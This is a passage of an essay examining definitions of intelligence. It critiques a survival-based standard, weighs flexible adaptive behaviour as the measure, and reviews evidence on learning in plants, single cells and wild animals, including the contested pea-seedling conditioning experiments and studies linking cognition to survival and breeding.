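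Klotz then lists lineages that have lasted far longer without general intelligence. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, go back 2.7 to 3.5 billion years. Nautiloids, the shelled relatives of squid, go back about 500 million, horseshoe crabs about 450 million, sharks more than 400 million and crocodilians about 250 million. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Klotz concludes that a lineage does not need general intelligence to last, and he is plainly right about that.

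Klotz also suspects that general intelligence may be harmful, partly because of evidence on brain size and extinction, but mainly because of what he calls the existential risk paradox. Humans have developed several ways to wipe themselves out, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and perhaps misaligned artificial superintelligence. He argues that no other species has created dangers of that size for itself. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He thinks this danger follows from general intelligence itself, because the understanding that lets people cure a disease also lets them make one. Any generally intelligent species might therefore soon become able to destroy itself. He applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence, which he thinks could inherit the danger even if it shared human goals.

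Klotz accepts persistence as the fair measure of success but does not accept that intelligence is whatever brings success. He distinguishes the survival value of intelligence from its other uses and its intrinsic worth, and asks how much survival value it has. That question makes sense only if intelligence and survival are different things. Like Klotz, Sternberg considers the possibility that intelligent species end up destroying themselves, but he rejects it because he takes intelligence to be adaptive by definition. This settles by definition a question that Klotz treats as empirical, yet whether a species that can build nuclear weapons is likely to last does not depend on what we call its abilities.

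Klotz overstates the contrast with other species. Cyanobacteria, his longest-lasting example, filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life at the time. Some geologists think the oxygen also destroyed so much methane, a greenhouse gas, that the planet froze. Cyanobacteria survived, but they did not live harmlessly. The idea that general intelligence regularly leads to self-destruction rests on a single example, humans, who have not destroyed themselves.

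The objection Klotz finds most compelling is that intelligence can also prevent extinction. He grants that no unintelligent species could deliberately stop a mass extinction, but replies that no intelligent species has yet prevented its own extinction, and that the benefit has to outweigh the new dangers intelligence creates. He adds that humans seem to create dangers faster than they learn to control them.

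His last reply is plausible for nuclear weapons, but people have made more progress on asteroids than he allows. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and shortened the time it takes to complete an orbit by about half an hour. Dimorphos posed no threat, and a dangerous asteroid might be much larger or arrive with little warning. Still, this was a first test of the kind of defence Sagan had called for, which horseshoe crabs are unable to attempt.

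### How old is a horseshoe crab?

Klotz compares the 450 million years of horseshoe crabs, a large group, with the 300,000 years of a single species, *Homo sapiens*. The oldest horseshoe crab fossils belong to species that died out long ago, and none of the four living species is close to 450 million years old. Mayr supposed that an average species might last about 100,000 years, in which case *Homo sapiens* has already lasted three times as long as the average. He added that the widespread, populous species palaeontologists usually find last for millions of years. Humans are also widespread and populous, but those species are extinct and humans are not, so our 300,000 years so far do not show that we are a short-lived species.

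We could instead compare horseshoe crabs, which biologists often class as an order, with primates, the order that includes humans. Primates are about 60 million years old, so horseshoe crabs have lasted seven or eight times as long, rather than 1,500 times. Even this comparison is shaky, because taxonomists do not assign ranks by age, and an order of horseshoe crabs is not the same sort of unit as an order of mammals.

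The age of our lineage depends on which group we choose, since a person is a human, a primate, a mammal and a chordate all at once. Mammals go back more than 200 million years, nearly as far as crocodilians. Chordates had appeared by the end of the Cambrian, about 485 million years ago, which makes them older than horseshoe crabs.

Every living thing, whether a person, a crab or a bacterium, descends from an unbroken line of ancestors that goes back about 3.8 billion years, to the beginning of life. When the first horseshoe crabs appeared, our own ancestors were fish-like animals. Their line did not die out, but their descendants changed and biologists gave them other names. Sagan relied on the same fact when he told Mayr that bacteria had become smart. If a lineage persists for as long as it has living descendants, no living thing ranks above another by descent alone.

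Horseshoe crabs have kept roughly the same body for 450 million years. Klotz counts such stability as an achievement, and mentions sulphur bacteria whose form has hardly changed in 2.3 billion years. But a lineage can also survive by changing. If only unchanged lineages counted as persisting, we would have to say that some ancient fish failed because their descendants became mammals. A lineage whose fossils look the same may also have changed its chemistry or behaviour, which fossils seldom record, and Klotz himself calls the term "living fossil" somewhat misleading.

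Lineages do differ in whether they have died out. Trilobites, armoured sea animals that looked a little like horseshoe crabs, disappeared after about 270 million years and left no descendants. A survival standard would work better if it compared how often similar lineages die out without descendants, rather than how long each named group has existed.

### Luck, armour and wide oceans

A lineage that has outlasted its rivals may simply have been lucky. Imagine 1,000 identical lineages, each with a 1% chance of dying out in any million years. About half are left after 69 million years, and about 11 after 450 million years, since 1,000 × 0.99^450 is 10.9. A biologist who met only these 11 might try to find out what they had done right, even though they had the same bodies, behaviour and risk of extinction as the 989 that died out.

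Real lineages are not identical, so a long record is some evidence that a lineage had a lower risk of extinction. Suppose half of the 1,000 had a lower risk, 0.5% per million years. After 450 million years, about 52 of these would remain, along with about five of the others, so about nine out of ten survivors would come from the safer half. The biologist could reasonably bet that any survivor she met was one of the safer ones, but she could not tell from its age what had made it safer.

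Several traits that have little to do with intelligence could explain the survival of horseshoe crabs. They have hard shells, tolerate large changes in temperature and saltiness, and lay tens of thousands of eggs in a season. The living species are split between the Atlantic coast of North America and the coasts of Asia, so a disaster in one region would probably spare the other. *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that Klotz mentions, can survive radiation that would kill almost any other cell. If intelligence is whatever brings success, then a shell, a wide geographic range and resistance to radiation are all kinds of intelligence, and very few people would recognise that as the concept they know.

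Klotz acknowledges the problem of luck, which he calls survivorship bias. For every line of cyanobacteria that lasted, he writes, many others may have died out. He replies that some lineages without general intelligence have lasted for an extraordinarily long time, whereas no generally intelligent lineage has yet done so. This is true, but there have been far more lineages without general intelligence. If Mayr's guess of 50 billion species is roughly right, it is no surprise that a few groups have lasted for hundreds of millions of years. On Klotz's account there is only one generally intelligent species, and it began 300,000 years ago, so it could not yet have lasted for 450 million years. No group of bats has lasted that long either, but this does not show that flying is a poor strategy for mammals.

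The human record also provides little evidence about the future. A species with a 50% chance of dying out in any given million years would still have about an 81% chance of surviving its first 300,000 years. Humans could be that fragile, or far more robust, and their history so far would look the same. The record provides even less evidence about the dangers that worry Klotz most, since nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 of those 300,000 years. All this supports his more cautious conclusion that nobody knows the long-term survival value of general intelligence, but not his suggestion that the value may be negative, which depends on how dangerous the new weapons and technologies turn out to be.

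### Borrowing an answer from fitness

If intelligence is defined as the survival of a lineage, it cannot explain why a lineage survives. "Survival of the fittest" has the same problem if "the fittest" means the ones that survive. Suppose someone says that horseshoe crabs have lasted so long because they are intelligent. If we ask how she knows they are intelligent, she can only answer that they have lasted so long.

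In 1979 the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed that fitness is a propensity, a tendency that something has because of its physical make-up, whether or not it ever shows. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Similarly, a crab that is equally likely to leave no surviving young or four has an expected number of two (½ × 0 + ½ × 4), however many it actually leaves. The fitter of two animals can therefore die first, and fitness can help explain survival because the two are distinct.

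Ten years later, Mills and Beatty had themselves become critics of the propensity view, as *Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober, 2001) recounts. One difficulty was explaining why fitness should cover only a single generation. Millstein (2016) still defends the view in *Probability in Biology*, but she ties fitness to a particular environment, population and number of generations. The claim that fitter organisms tend to leave more offspring also remains nearly true by definition. Biologists explain more when they show which traits make an organism fitter, such as a thicker shell that helps a crab escape predators.

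A defender of the survival standard could borrow this idea and define intelligence as a lineage's propensity to persist. This definition would remove the effect of luck, because all 1,000 identical lineages would be equally intelligent, including the 989 that died out. It would also avoid the circularity, since an intelligent lineage could die out and an unintelligent one could survive. But a lineage's age would then be only evidence of its intelligence, and often weak evidence, because each lineage has only one history.

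She would also have to specify the environment and the length of time, as Millstein does for fitness. Humans may have better prospects than horseshoe crabs if the main threat is an asteroid that astronomers can see coming, but the crabs probably have better prospects if it is nuclear war. The ranking would change with the threat even though neither species' ability to learn or solve problems had changed.

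A bigger problem is that the new definition still counts a protective shell as intelligence. If two lineages have exactly the same propensity to persist, one because its members remember where they have found food and the other because nothing can bite through them, they are equally intelligent under this definition. The propensity view works for fitness because biologists want that concept to cover everything that helps an organism survive and reproduce, including armour, but hardly anyone has wanted "intelligence" to cover so much.

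The defender could restrict her definition to the part of a lineage's chances of survival that comes from what its members learn, remember and decide. This definition is much better, and horseshoe crabs would probably no longer rank near the top under it. But she would then need to say which behaviour counts and how much it helps, which she could learn only by watching what individual animals do when their circumstances change.

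## Flexible adaptive behaviour as the measure of intelligence

In a 1974 book on the evolution of intelligence, David Stenhouse defined intelligent behaviour as behaviour that varies adaptively within the lifetime of the individual. This definition sets aside what an animal is born with and considers only how it changes its behaviour when its surroundings change. It therefore excludes traits such as a crab's thick shell, which protects the crab whatever it does.

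The word "lifetime" excludes evolution. When soot darkened the trees of industrial England, peppered moths became darker over several decades, which hid them from birds. The lineage adapted, but no adult moth changed colour. "Adaptively" means that the change must help the individual survive or reproduce, so aimless variety doesn't count. A biologist who adopts this definition can test a living animal instead of asking how long its lineage has lasted, and Neanderthals no longer rank below barnacles just because they died out.

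### What has to change, and what counts as success

Several other definitions resemble Stenhouse's. In *Plant intelligence dux*, Trewavas (2024) quotes the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who called intelligence "not an entity within the organism but a quality of behaviour". She considered behaviour intelligent if it effectively met the demands of a changing environment. Because those demands differ between species, she thought there was more than one kind of intelligence. A crow and a crab could each be intelligent in its own surroundings, and there might be no answer to which is more intelligent.

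In 1890 the psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. If someone puts a card between the filings and the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs over it or finds another way round. Romeo can change his path as often as he needs to while keeping the same goal, but the filings' path is fixed. Later writers shortened this to "the same goal by different means". James was looking for the mark of a mind, and did not say that the goal had to be survival.

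Pamela Lyon, a philosopher who writes about bacteria, defines cognition rather than intelligence. In *The cognitive cell* (2015) she starts from a standard definition in animal psychology, the mechanisms by which animals acquire, process, store and act on information, and emphasises what those mechanisms do for an organism that has to stay alive in a particular place. *Counting with Cilia* quotes a similar definition from basal cognition, the study of learning, memory and decision-making in organisms without brains. This definition covers the capacities an organism uses to get to know its surroundings, and to explore, exploit or avoid them, "in the furtherance of existential goals", meaning the basic goals of surviving, growing and reproducing.

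The computer scientist Pei Wang wanted a definition that would also fit machines. He defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. As Chen explains, Wang judges effort more than outcome, so an intelligent system makes the best of what it has but may still fail. In a 2018 survey of AI researchers and engineers, 56% of respondents agreed with this definition, more than agreed with any of the other eight in the survey.

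All these definitions cover a crow that works out how to open a new kind of bin, but they differ on less ordinary cases. A couple who use contraception plan ahead, choose among several methods and switch if one does not suit them, so they easily pass James's test. But they will probably leave fewer children, so their behaviour is not intelligent if we take Stenhouse's definition literally. A sailor adrift in a lifeboat may ration his water, rig a sail from his shirt and still die. Wang could call him intelligent, but Anastasi's definition requires methods that work.

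Lyon's definition is the widest, because an organism can use information to stay alive without changing how it does so. A swimming bacterium compares the sugar around it now with the sugar a few seconds ago, and turns less often while the level is rising, which carries it towards food. The Oxford University Press blog post *What exactly is intelligence?* describes this as a choice that takes assessment. The bacterium's path is different every time, but the rule it follows may be the same. If a different path counts as varied behaviour, nearly everything alive behaves intelligently, but if the rule itself has to change, we need evidence that the organism's past has altered how it responds.

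### Plants with a past

None of these definitions mentions a brain. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime moulds, argues that organisms without brains live in the same changeable and dangerous world as animals and would benefit just as much from storing information about it. The authors therefore find it strange to reserve the word "cognition" for creatures with nerves. Their argument is a good reason to look for learning in brainless organisms, but experiments have to show whether it occurs, because many organisms lack abilities that would be useful to them.

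Plants certainly change what they do. In *Are plants cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo describe an experiment in which researchers simulated different neighbours competing for light with creeping cinquefoil, a low plant that spreads by runners. Cinquefoil grew more upright beside short, dense neighbours, which it could outgrow. Beside tall, dense ones it grew larger leaves, which work better in shade, and beside tall, sparse ones it sent longer runners towards the gaps. This looks like James's fixed end with changing means. However, cinquefoil may have evolved these three responses and a way to detect which kind of shade it is in, so it need not have learned anything.

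Priming is better evidence that a plant's past affects its behaviour. A plant attacked by an insect or a disease switches on its chemical defences, and it often responds faster and more strongly to a later attack. Trewavas, a plant biologist who has argued for plant intelligence since the late 1990s, regards priming as memory and cites a review that lists 15 examples. The mechanism probably includes changes in how cells package their DNA, which make it easier to switch the same genes on again. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, grades the evidence for a range of plant abilities and accepts priming as well established. She considers it compatible with a minimal kind of memory, but not enough to show cognition.

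If producing defensive chemicals counts as behaviour, priming meets Stenhouse's definition. But then vaccination seems to meet it too. After a measles vaccine, a child's immune system responds faster to measles, which helps her survive and happens within her lifetime, yet nobody thinks the vaccine has made her more intelligent. Trewavas also cites more than 60 reports of plants passing on the effects of stress to their descendants, in some cases for nine generations, and compares this to culture. This inheritance fits Stenhouse's definition less well than priming does, because the plants that benefit are not the ones that experienced the stress.

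Some experimenters have tested plants with methods from animal psychology. *Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaves when something disturbs it. This may protect it from animals, but it also reduces the light the plant receives. In 2014 Monica Gagliano and colleagues dropped potted mimosas 15 centimetres in batches of 60 drops. The falls did no harm, and the plants began to reopen their leaves during the first batch and had stopped folding them by its end. Plants in dim light, which had the least light to spare, stopped sooner than plants in bright light. When dropped again 28 days later, some still kept their leaves open.

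Psychologists call a declining response to a harmless, repeated event habituation, and regard it as one of the simplest kinds of learning. A plant might also stop folding its leaves from exhaustion, but exhaustion seems unlikely to last 28 days. Rosciglione still calls the interpretation debated, and would accept the result as possible evidence of minimal learning only if experimenters ruled out other physiological explanations.

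### Pea seedlings in a maze

Associative learning is more demanding because the learner has to connect two events. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that had regularly come before food. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, tried a similar experiment with peas, using a small fan in place of the sound and blue light in place of the food.

The experimenters grew 45 pea seedlings in the dark, each in its own Y-shaped pipe. Three times a day for three days, a fan ran for 90 minutes, and a light came on an hour after the fan started and stayed on for an hour. For some seedlings the light was always in the same arm of the pipe as the fan, and for the others it was always in the opposite arm. The experimenters moved the light between the arms, so only the fan showed where the light would appear next. On the fourth day, as the seedlings reached the fork,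 26 got the fan without the light. The experimenters placed the fan so that a seedling that had learned the connection would grow into one arm, while a seedling that grew towards the last light it had received would grow into the other. The remaining 19 seedlings got neither fan nor light.

All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew towards where the light had last been. Of the 26 exposed to the fan, 17 grew the way the fan predicted (62% of one group and 69% of the other). If each seedling had chosen an arm at random, at least 17 would have chosen the predicted arm about one time in twelve, so this result is not very impressive by itself. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that random choice is the wrong comparison, since undisturbed peas always grew towards the light's last position. But if the fan merely disrupted that habit, the seedlings would have scattered between the two arms, and the result could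 have looked much the same.

In a second experiment on 83 seedlings, the effect appeared only when training took place during what was daytime for the plants. Gagliano and colleagues suggest that peas learn when light is worth finding. However, at other times the undisturbed seedlings also stopped growing reliably towards where the light had last been, so the test may not have worked then.

Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the first experiment with more plants. Markel had the results scored by an observer who did not know how each plant had been trained, and added controls to check whether the fan disrupted growth towards the light. One arrangement compared 61 trained plants that got the fan with 60 that did not, and the other compared 42 with 40. Neither comparison showed a significant difference. Markel's undisturbed plants also tended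 only weakly to grow towards where the light had last been, whereas Gagliano's had done so every time.

This last result makes the failure harder to interpret. If peas do not tend strongly to grow towards where they last had light, the original experiment lacks the baseline that made its result striking, but a new experiment is also less likely to detect learning. Markel used a different variety of pea because the original was unavailable, and had to discard about 40% of the plants, mostly because they grew too fast or too slowly. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that Markel's procedure could not have tested for associative learning. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, answered that the differences in equipment could not explain the failure.

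Rosciglione concludes that nobody has robustly replicated the original result and that it doesn't yet support any claim about cognition. According to *Debunking a myth*, a critique of plant consciousness by Jon Mallatt and colleagues, experimenters have looked for associative learning in plants since the 1960s with mixed results, and nobody had replicated any of the positive ones. Peas may still be able to learn by association, but one small experiment that others cannot reproduce is weak evidence that they can.

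### Single cells

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped cell that lives in ponds and anchors itself to plants. In the early 1900s the biologist Herbert Jennings repeatedly squirted an irritating powder at it. At first it bent away. When that did not work, it reversed the beating of the tiny hairs around its mouth, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. In 1967 two researchers failed to reproduce this, but they had used a different species that readily swims away. Joseph Dexter and colleagues tested Jennings's species again in 2019 and found the same range of responses, though not always in the same order.

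Trewavas describes this as learning by trial and error. *Stentor* fits James's test, since it keeps trying new ways to escape the powder. But a cell could work through an inherited list of responses without learning anything. A cell that skipped the responses that had failed last time would be better evidence of learning. Jennings did, however, report that a cell which had already contracted would contract at once when the powder came back, so its recent past seems to affect its behaviour, at least for a short while.

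Slime moulds provide clearer evidence of habituation. In 2016 Audrey Dussutour and colleagues made *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with many nuclei, cross a bridge laced with bitter but harmless doses of quinine or caffeine to reach food. The slime moulds hesitated at first, but within about six days they crossed as quickly as others crossed a plain bridge. After two days without the bitter substance, they hesitated again. Those that had got used to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, so they had not simply become less sensitive to everything. According to The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn*, slime moulds can also solve mazes but have not yet shown convincing signs of associative learning.

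Scientists have disputed for a century whether any single cell learns by association. In the 1950s Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria, their food, into a dish of *Paramecium*, and found that the cells later gathered around a clean wire. Critics suspected that bacteria left in the water had attracted the cells. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, think that scientists dismissed Gelber too quickly, partly because they had already decided that single cells could not learn. Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues (2021), in *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*, reported associative conditioning in several species.

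In *Where Association Ends*, Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues (2021) reviewed the experiments on invertebrates, plants and single-celled organisms. They found growing evidence that many groups of invertebrates learn by association, connecting one event with another, but no adequate evidence that plants or single-celled organisms do. That boundary may move, because researchers have studied *Paramecium* less than rats. There is fairly good evidence, however, that organisms without nerves habituate.

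### Does "learning" mean the same thing in a plant?

In 2018 the philosopher Fred Adams argued that plant scientists and animal psychologists could not mean the same thing by "learn". He thought that what plant scientists call learning was genetic change over generations, whereas animals learn during their own lives. He compared a plant that folds its leaves in the cold to a garage door that stops when a sensor detects something in the way, since both respond to information without thinking. He would reserve "cognition" for creatures with beliefs and concepts.

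Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that the mimosas changed their behaviour in their own lifetimes. If the experiment is sound, Adams is wrong on that point. They also think plants are more sophisticated than garage doors. In one experiment, the roots of thale cress, a small weed that botanists often study, grew down through ordinary gel towards a salty layer, then bent upwards before they reached it. The roots were responding to both gravity and salt. But Segundo-Ortin and Calvo admit that a simple rule might explain this, with enough salt overriding the pull of gravity, and a garage door with two sensors could follow a rule like that.

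Even if peas and dogs both learn by association, they might not share an ability in the sense biologists usually care about. Bats and butterflies both fly, but their wings evolved separately and are built differently. Biologists who compare species therefore classify body parts by ancestry as well as by function. Figdor (2022) argues in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?* that scientists should classify cognitive abilities the same way. In *Individuating Cognitive Characters*, she uses signalling between plant cells as one of her test cases. Gagliano and colleagues themselves suggest that associative learning evolved separately in plants and animals.

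If they are right, a pea's learning would be related to a dog's roughly as a butterfly's wing is to a bat's. Butterflies and bats both literally fly, so peas and dogs could both literally learn. But findings about bats' wings may not hold for butterflies' wings, and psychologists should be just as careful about applying findings about dogs to peas. This hardly matters for Stenhouse's definition, which depends only on what the behaviour achieves.

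### The quarrel over plant intelligence

In 2007, 36 plant scientists signed a published letter objecting to "plant neurobiology", a new field whose founders compared signalling in plants to nervous systems. They argued that plants have no neurons, synapses or brains, and that borrowing these words added nothing to plant science. Trewavas believes that they signed a "false prospectus" because the organisers left out contrary evidence. He wrote to most of the signatories to ask for their reasons, and only four replied. Two said the quarrel would soon fade, and two thought the field was a new version of *The Secret Life of Plants*, a popular book from 1973 that credited plants with feelings.

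Four replies are too few to show what 36 people thought. But Trewavas also points out that the letter did not discuss intelligence, which is a fair reply to anyone who cites it as a verdict on intelligence. If intelligence is adaptive behaviour, a plant does not need neurons to have it. Trewavas blurs this point by saying that intelligence almost certainly requires "neural networks", by which he means networks of interacting proteins inside cells.

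The dispute resumed when Kingsland and Taiz (2024), in *Plant "intelligence" and the misuse of historical sources as evidence*, accused the defenders of plant intelligence of misquoting famous scientists. One example is a sentence that Trewavas had twice credited to Darwin, which bases intelligence on how efficiently a species does what it needs to survive. Trewavas replies that the sentence accurately summarises Darwin's view, and that whether Darwin wrote it is "irrelevant to me".

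Trewavas's readers will assume that the sentence he attributed to Darwin is in Darwin's own words, but it is a doubtful summary of Darwin's view. The sentence is about species, while Darwin's remarks on earthworms concern individuals. Darwin had watched earthworms drag leaves into their burrows, and by Trewavas's account about 80–85% of them pulled pointed leaves in by the tip, which is the easiest way. Darwin's friend George Romanes told him that we can safely infer intelligence only when an individual profits from its own experience. Darwin replied that a worm that tries one way and then another until it succeeds does profit from experience, at least on that occasion. This is close to Stenhouse's definition, which is also about individuals.

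Kingsland and Taiz add that even accurate quotations from great scientists are no evidence that plants are intelligent. Paco Calvo, Vicente Raja and Miguel Segundo-Ortin, who defend research on plant cognition, agree in *Don't jump the gun quite yet* (2024). Nick (2025) wrote in *Understanding otherness*, an editorial in the journal that printed the exchange, that neither side had produced new experiments designed to test plant intelligence since their last debate there four years earlier. But he credited Trewavas with discussing evidence and defining intelligence, which few others in the debate had done.

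Personal beliefs, rather than evidence, may divide the two sides. Khattar, Calvo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence*, surveyed plant scientists and found that their opinions correlated with personal beliefs, such as openness to spirituality and traditional knowledge, but not with their discipline, expertise or familiarity with the evidence. Only about 10% of the people invited took part, and they first had to read a short essay introducing the idea of plant intelligence, so the survey is a poor guide to what plant scientists in general think. Trewavas also hopes that calling plants intelligent will help to conserve them, but that is a moral reason for using the word, not a scientific one.

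### Tardigrades, viruses and starlings

Many people who accept all the evidence about plants still object that adaptation is too broad a standard. Chen, drawing on the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai (2024), says that it would count bacteria as intelligent. His own examples are viruses that infect several species; tardigrades, which survive freezing and enormous pressure; and jumping spiders, which hunt different prey in different ways. He also repeats Gignac and Szodorai's example of bird migration, which is a successful adaptation but partly instinctive.

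Not all of these examples count against Stenhouse. A virus does not change its behaviour to suit its host. It either fits the host's cells or it doesn't, and a population of viruses becomes better at infecting a new host through mutation and selection. Jumping spiders are a bad example because some of them may be more intelligent than people assume. One group, *Portia*, hunts other spiders by plucking their webs, tries different signals until one works, and takes long detours during which it loses sight of its prey.

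Tardigrades are a problem for Stenhouse's definition of intelligence. When its surroundings dry out, a tardigrade pulls in its legs, shrinks into a barrel shape and almost stops its metabolism. The definition counts this as intelligent behaviour because the animal changes what it does, within its lifetime, in a way that saves its life, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

One repair is to require learning. This would exclude a tardigrade that dries out the same way every time and, as far as anyone knows, cinquefoil. If habituation is enough, slime moulds would count, and mimosas probably would too. Requiring associative learning would, on present evidence, limit intelligence to animals with nervous systems, but that still includes a nematode worm with 302 neurons. A learning requirement can also give odd results for humans. A person who proves in advance that switching is best in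 the Monty Hall problem has learned nothing from the game, while a practised pigeon has. She relies on earlier learning, but her intelligence shows in what she does with it, and a definition that mentions only learning leaves this out.

Another way to repair the definition is to require success in new conditions. Migrating birds show why this is appealing. In the 1950s the Dutch biologist A. C. Perdeck caught more than 11,000 starlings on their autumn migration through the Netherlands and released them in Switzerland. The young birds, which had never migrated before, mostly kept flying in the usual direction and ended up in southern France and Spain. Many of the adults changed course and headed for their normal winter home around the English Channel. Only the adults coped with a situation that neither they nor their ancestors were likely to have met. James would have recognised the difference,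 because the adults took a new route to the same goal.

But if success in new conditions is the measure, tardigrades count as intelligent again. In 2007 researchers sent some into orbit and exposed them to the vacuum of space, which no tardigrade had faced before, and many survived. Their way of coping with drought also protected them in a vacuum. A weed that spreads across a continent new to it would pass too, even if it does nothing there that it did not do at home. An octopus stranded in a car park would fail, however cleverly it tried to escape. Wang avoids this last result by judging effort instead of outcome, but that requires a way to measure effort.

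Chen considers a third way to fix the definition, counting an adaptation only if it results from the individual's own beliefs and desires. This would rule out tardigrades and viruses, and almost certainly plants. Chen rejects it because it would make the definition less exact and harder to test. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo have a similar complaint about Adams, whose requirement that an organism have concepts might exclude all nonhumans. That requirement would also be a case of Buckner's semantic anthropocentrism, since it would draw the line at the human level.

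The problem of testing is less serious than Chen suggests. The natural explanation of how Hare's chimpanzees competed for food is that they knew what their rival had seen. Western scrub jays can store food in a place where they will be hungry the next morning, which is some evidence that they want something for tomorrow. Experiments like these can support a claim about an animal's beliefs or desires without requiring it to have human concepts. They are difficult to design, and nobody has a good way to run them on a slime mould or perhaps even on a bee, so relying on them would leave many organisms unclassified. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, would rather not draw a line, and instead measure how much more efficiently than chance an organism searches for what it needs.

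The repairs work better together, as a test of whether an individual can reach a goal in conditions that are new to it by using what it has learned to change what it does. The adult starlings pass this test, but the young ones fail. Tardigrades fail even in orbit, because they do there what they would do in a dry patch of moss. An octopus that tries several ways out of the car park deserves at least some credit. The test is very close to what most people mean by solving a problem. Since the goal no longer has to be survival, the couple who use contraception would also pass, although they are using their intelligence to leave fewer descendants.

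## Do better learners and bigger-brained animals survive longer?

If the animals that made the best use of what they learned also survived longest, we would rank them in nearly the same order whether we judged intelligence by learning or by survival. Biologists have looked for this link among individual animals, in populations bred for bigger brains or faster learning, and across species.

### Following animals after a test

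Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, reviewed 45 studies of 26 species. In each study, researchers tested individual animals on abilities such as learning, memory, self-control or problem-solving. They then recorded how long the animals survived, how well they bred, or something likely to affect these, such as how efficiently they foraged. Of the 211 comparisons between test performance and later success, 149 (71%) showed no significant link. Better performers did better in 48 comparisons and worse in 14.

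If performance made no difference, about 5% of the 211 comparisons, or ten or eleven, would still be significant by chance, split roughly equally between positive and negative results. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 48 positive results, but journals have tended to prefer positive results, which could explain some of them. Studies with more animals were less likely to report a link, as one would expect if small studies often went unpublished when they found nothing. Also, 43 of the 62 significant results were restricted, for example to one sex or to heavier animals. None of the research teams had registered their predictions in advance, so some may have searched their data until they found a group in which the link held.

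The strongest evidence comes from animals whose lives depend on an ability that researchers can test directly. Mountain chickadees hide food and have to find it again in winter. *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees* reports a link between spatial ability and lifespan among 227 wild birds. According to *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues, 2025), chickadees with better spatial memory are more likely to survive the winter, and they inherit much of this ability. Spatial memory also differs between populations with harsher and milder winters, even when researchers raise the chicks in identical conditions. Natural selection seems to have adapted the birds' memory to their local winters.

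Results in other species are more mixed. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, tested 143 mice in an arid habitat. Mice that did better at problem-solving and self-control survived longer, but a combined score for general intelligence did not predict survival. Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, tested 198 grey mouse lemurs. Better performers lived longer, but so did heavier lemurs and more exploratory ones, even though explorers tended to do worse on the cognitive tests. A lemur could apparently live longer either by gathering information accurately or by exploring quickly.

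### The pheasants that were slow to change

In one study, the pheasants that adapted faster to a changed rule died sooner. Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *The quick are the dead*, raised chicks on a farm in Devon and taught them which wells in a board contained mealworms. The clue was the position of the well in one year and its colour in the next. They then switched the rewarded and empty wells and measured how much each chick improved under the new rule. At ten weeks old, the birds moved to a large open-topped pen and could fly out into the countryside. Of the 154 birds in the analysis, 76 were still alive 60 days later. The survivors had been about 30% slower to reverse what they had learned than the birds that died.

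The effect was about the same size in both years, but it was significant only in the first when the team analysed the years separately. That year they counted a bird as dead if it stopped appearing on the cameras at the feeders, which is less reliable than finding a carcass. Speed at learning the original rule had no consistent effect on survival. Fast learners survived better if they were heavy, and slow learners survived better if they were light.

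Madden and colleagues suggest that being slow to change helped pheasants because the farm rewarded birds that stuck to one strategy. Its grain-filled feeders stayed in the same places, so a bird that kept returning to one feeder would eat well, get to know the nearby hiding places and meet fewer predators. Fast reversers had also been more exploratory as chicks, which might have led them into danger, but exploration by itself did not predict survival. The birds that learned the first rule fastest were no slower to reverse it, so slow reversal seems unlikely to be a side effect of learning the first rule very well, a possibility Sol and colleagues raise. Among the striped mice, which had no farmer supplying them with food, surviving males were better at reversal.

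### Eggs are not the same as years

Fitness also depends on how many young an animal leaves, and problem-solving can help with one part of breeding but go with worse results in another. In a study described by Sol and colleagues, Ella Cole's team briefly brought 468 wild great tits into captivity, gave them a new problem to solve and followed their breeding after release. Females that solved the problem laid more eggs than those that did not. They also foraged over smaller areas and for less of the day, so they were probably better at finding food. But they deserted their nests more often, which cancelled out most or all of the advantage.

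Results from Australian magpies were more encouraging. In *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness*, Ashton, Ridley and colleagues (2018) tested 56 wild birds on four tasks: self-control, learning a colour, reversing that learning and remembering a location. Birds that did well on one task usually did well on the others, and a single general score accounted for about 65% of the variation. Among 22 females, those with better scores hatched more clutches and raised more young to independence. The researchers did not measure how long the females lived.

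Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, asks whether the general score reflects cognition or motivation, since a bird keener on cheese might do better at every task. Ashton and colleagues found no link between the adults' performance and their body size, foraging efficiency or wariness of the unfamiliar apparatus, which makes motivation a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. They also found that magpies in larger groups did better, apparently because growing up in a large group improved their abilities. Later work found no significant inherited variation in the magpies' learning. If that is right, females that learn well may raise more young without the next generation becoming better at learning.

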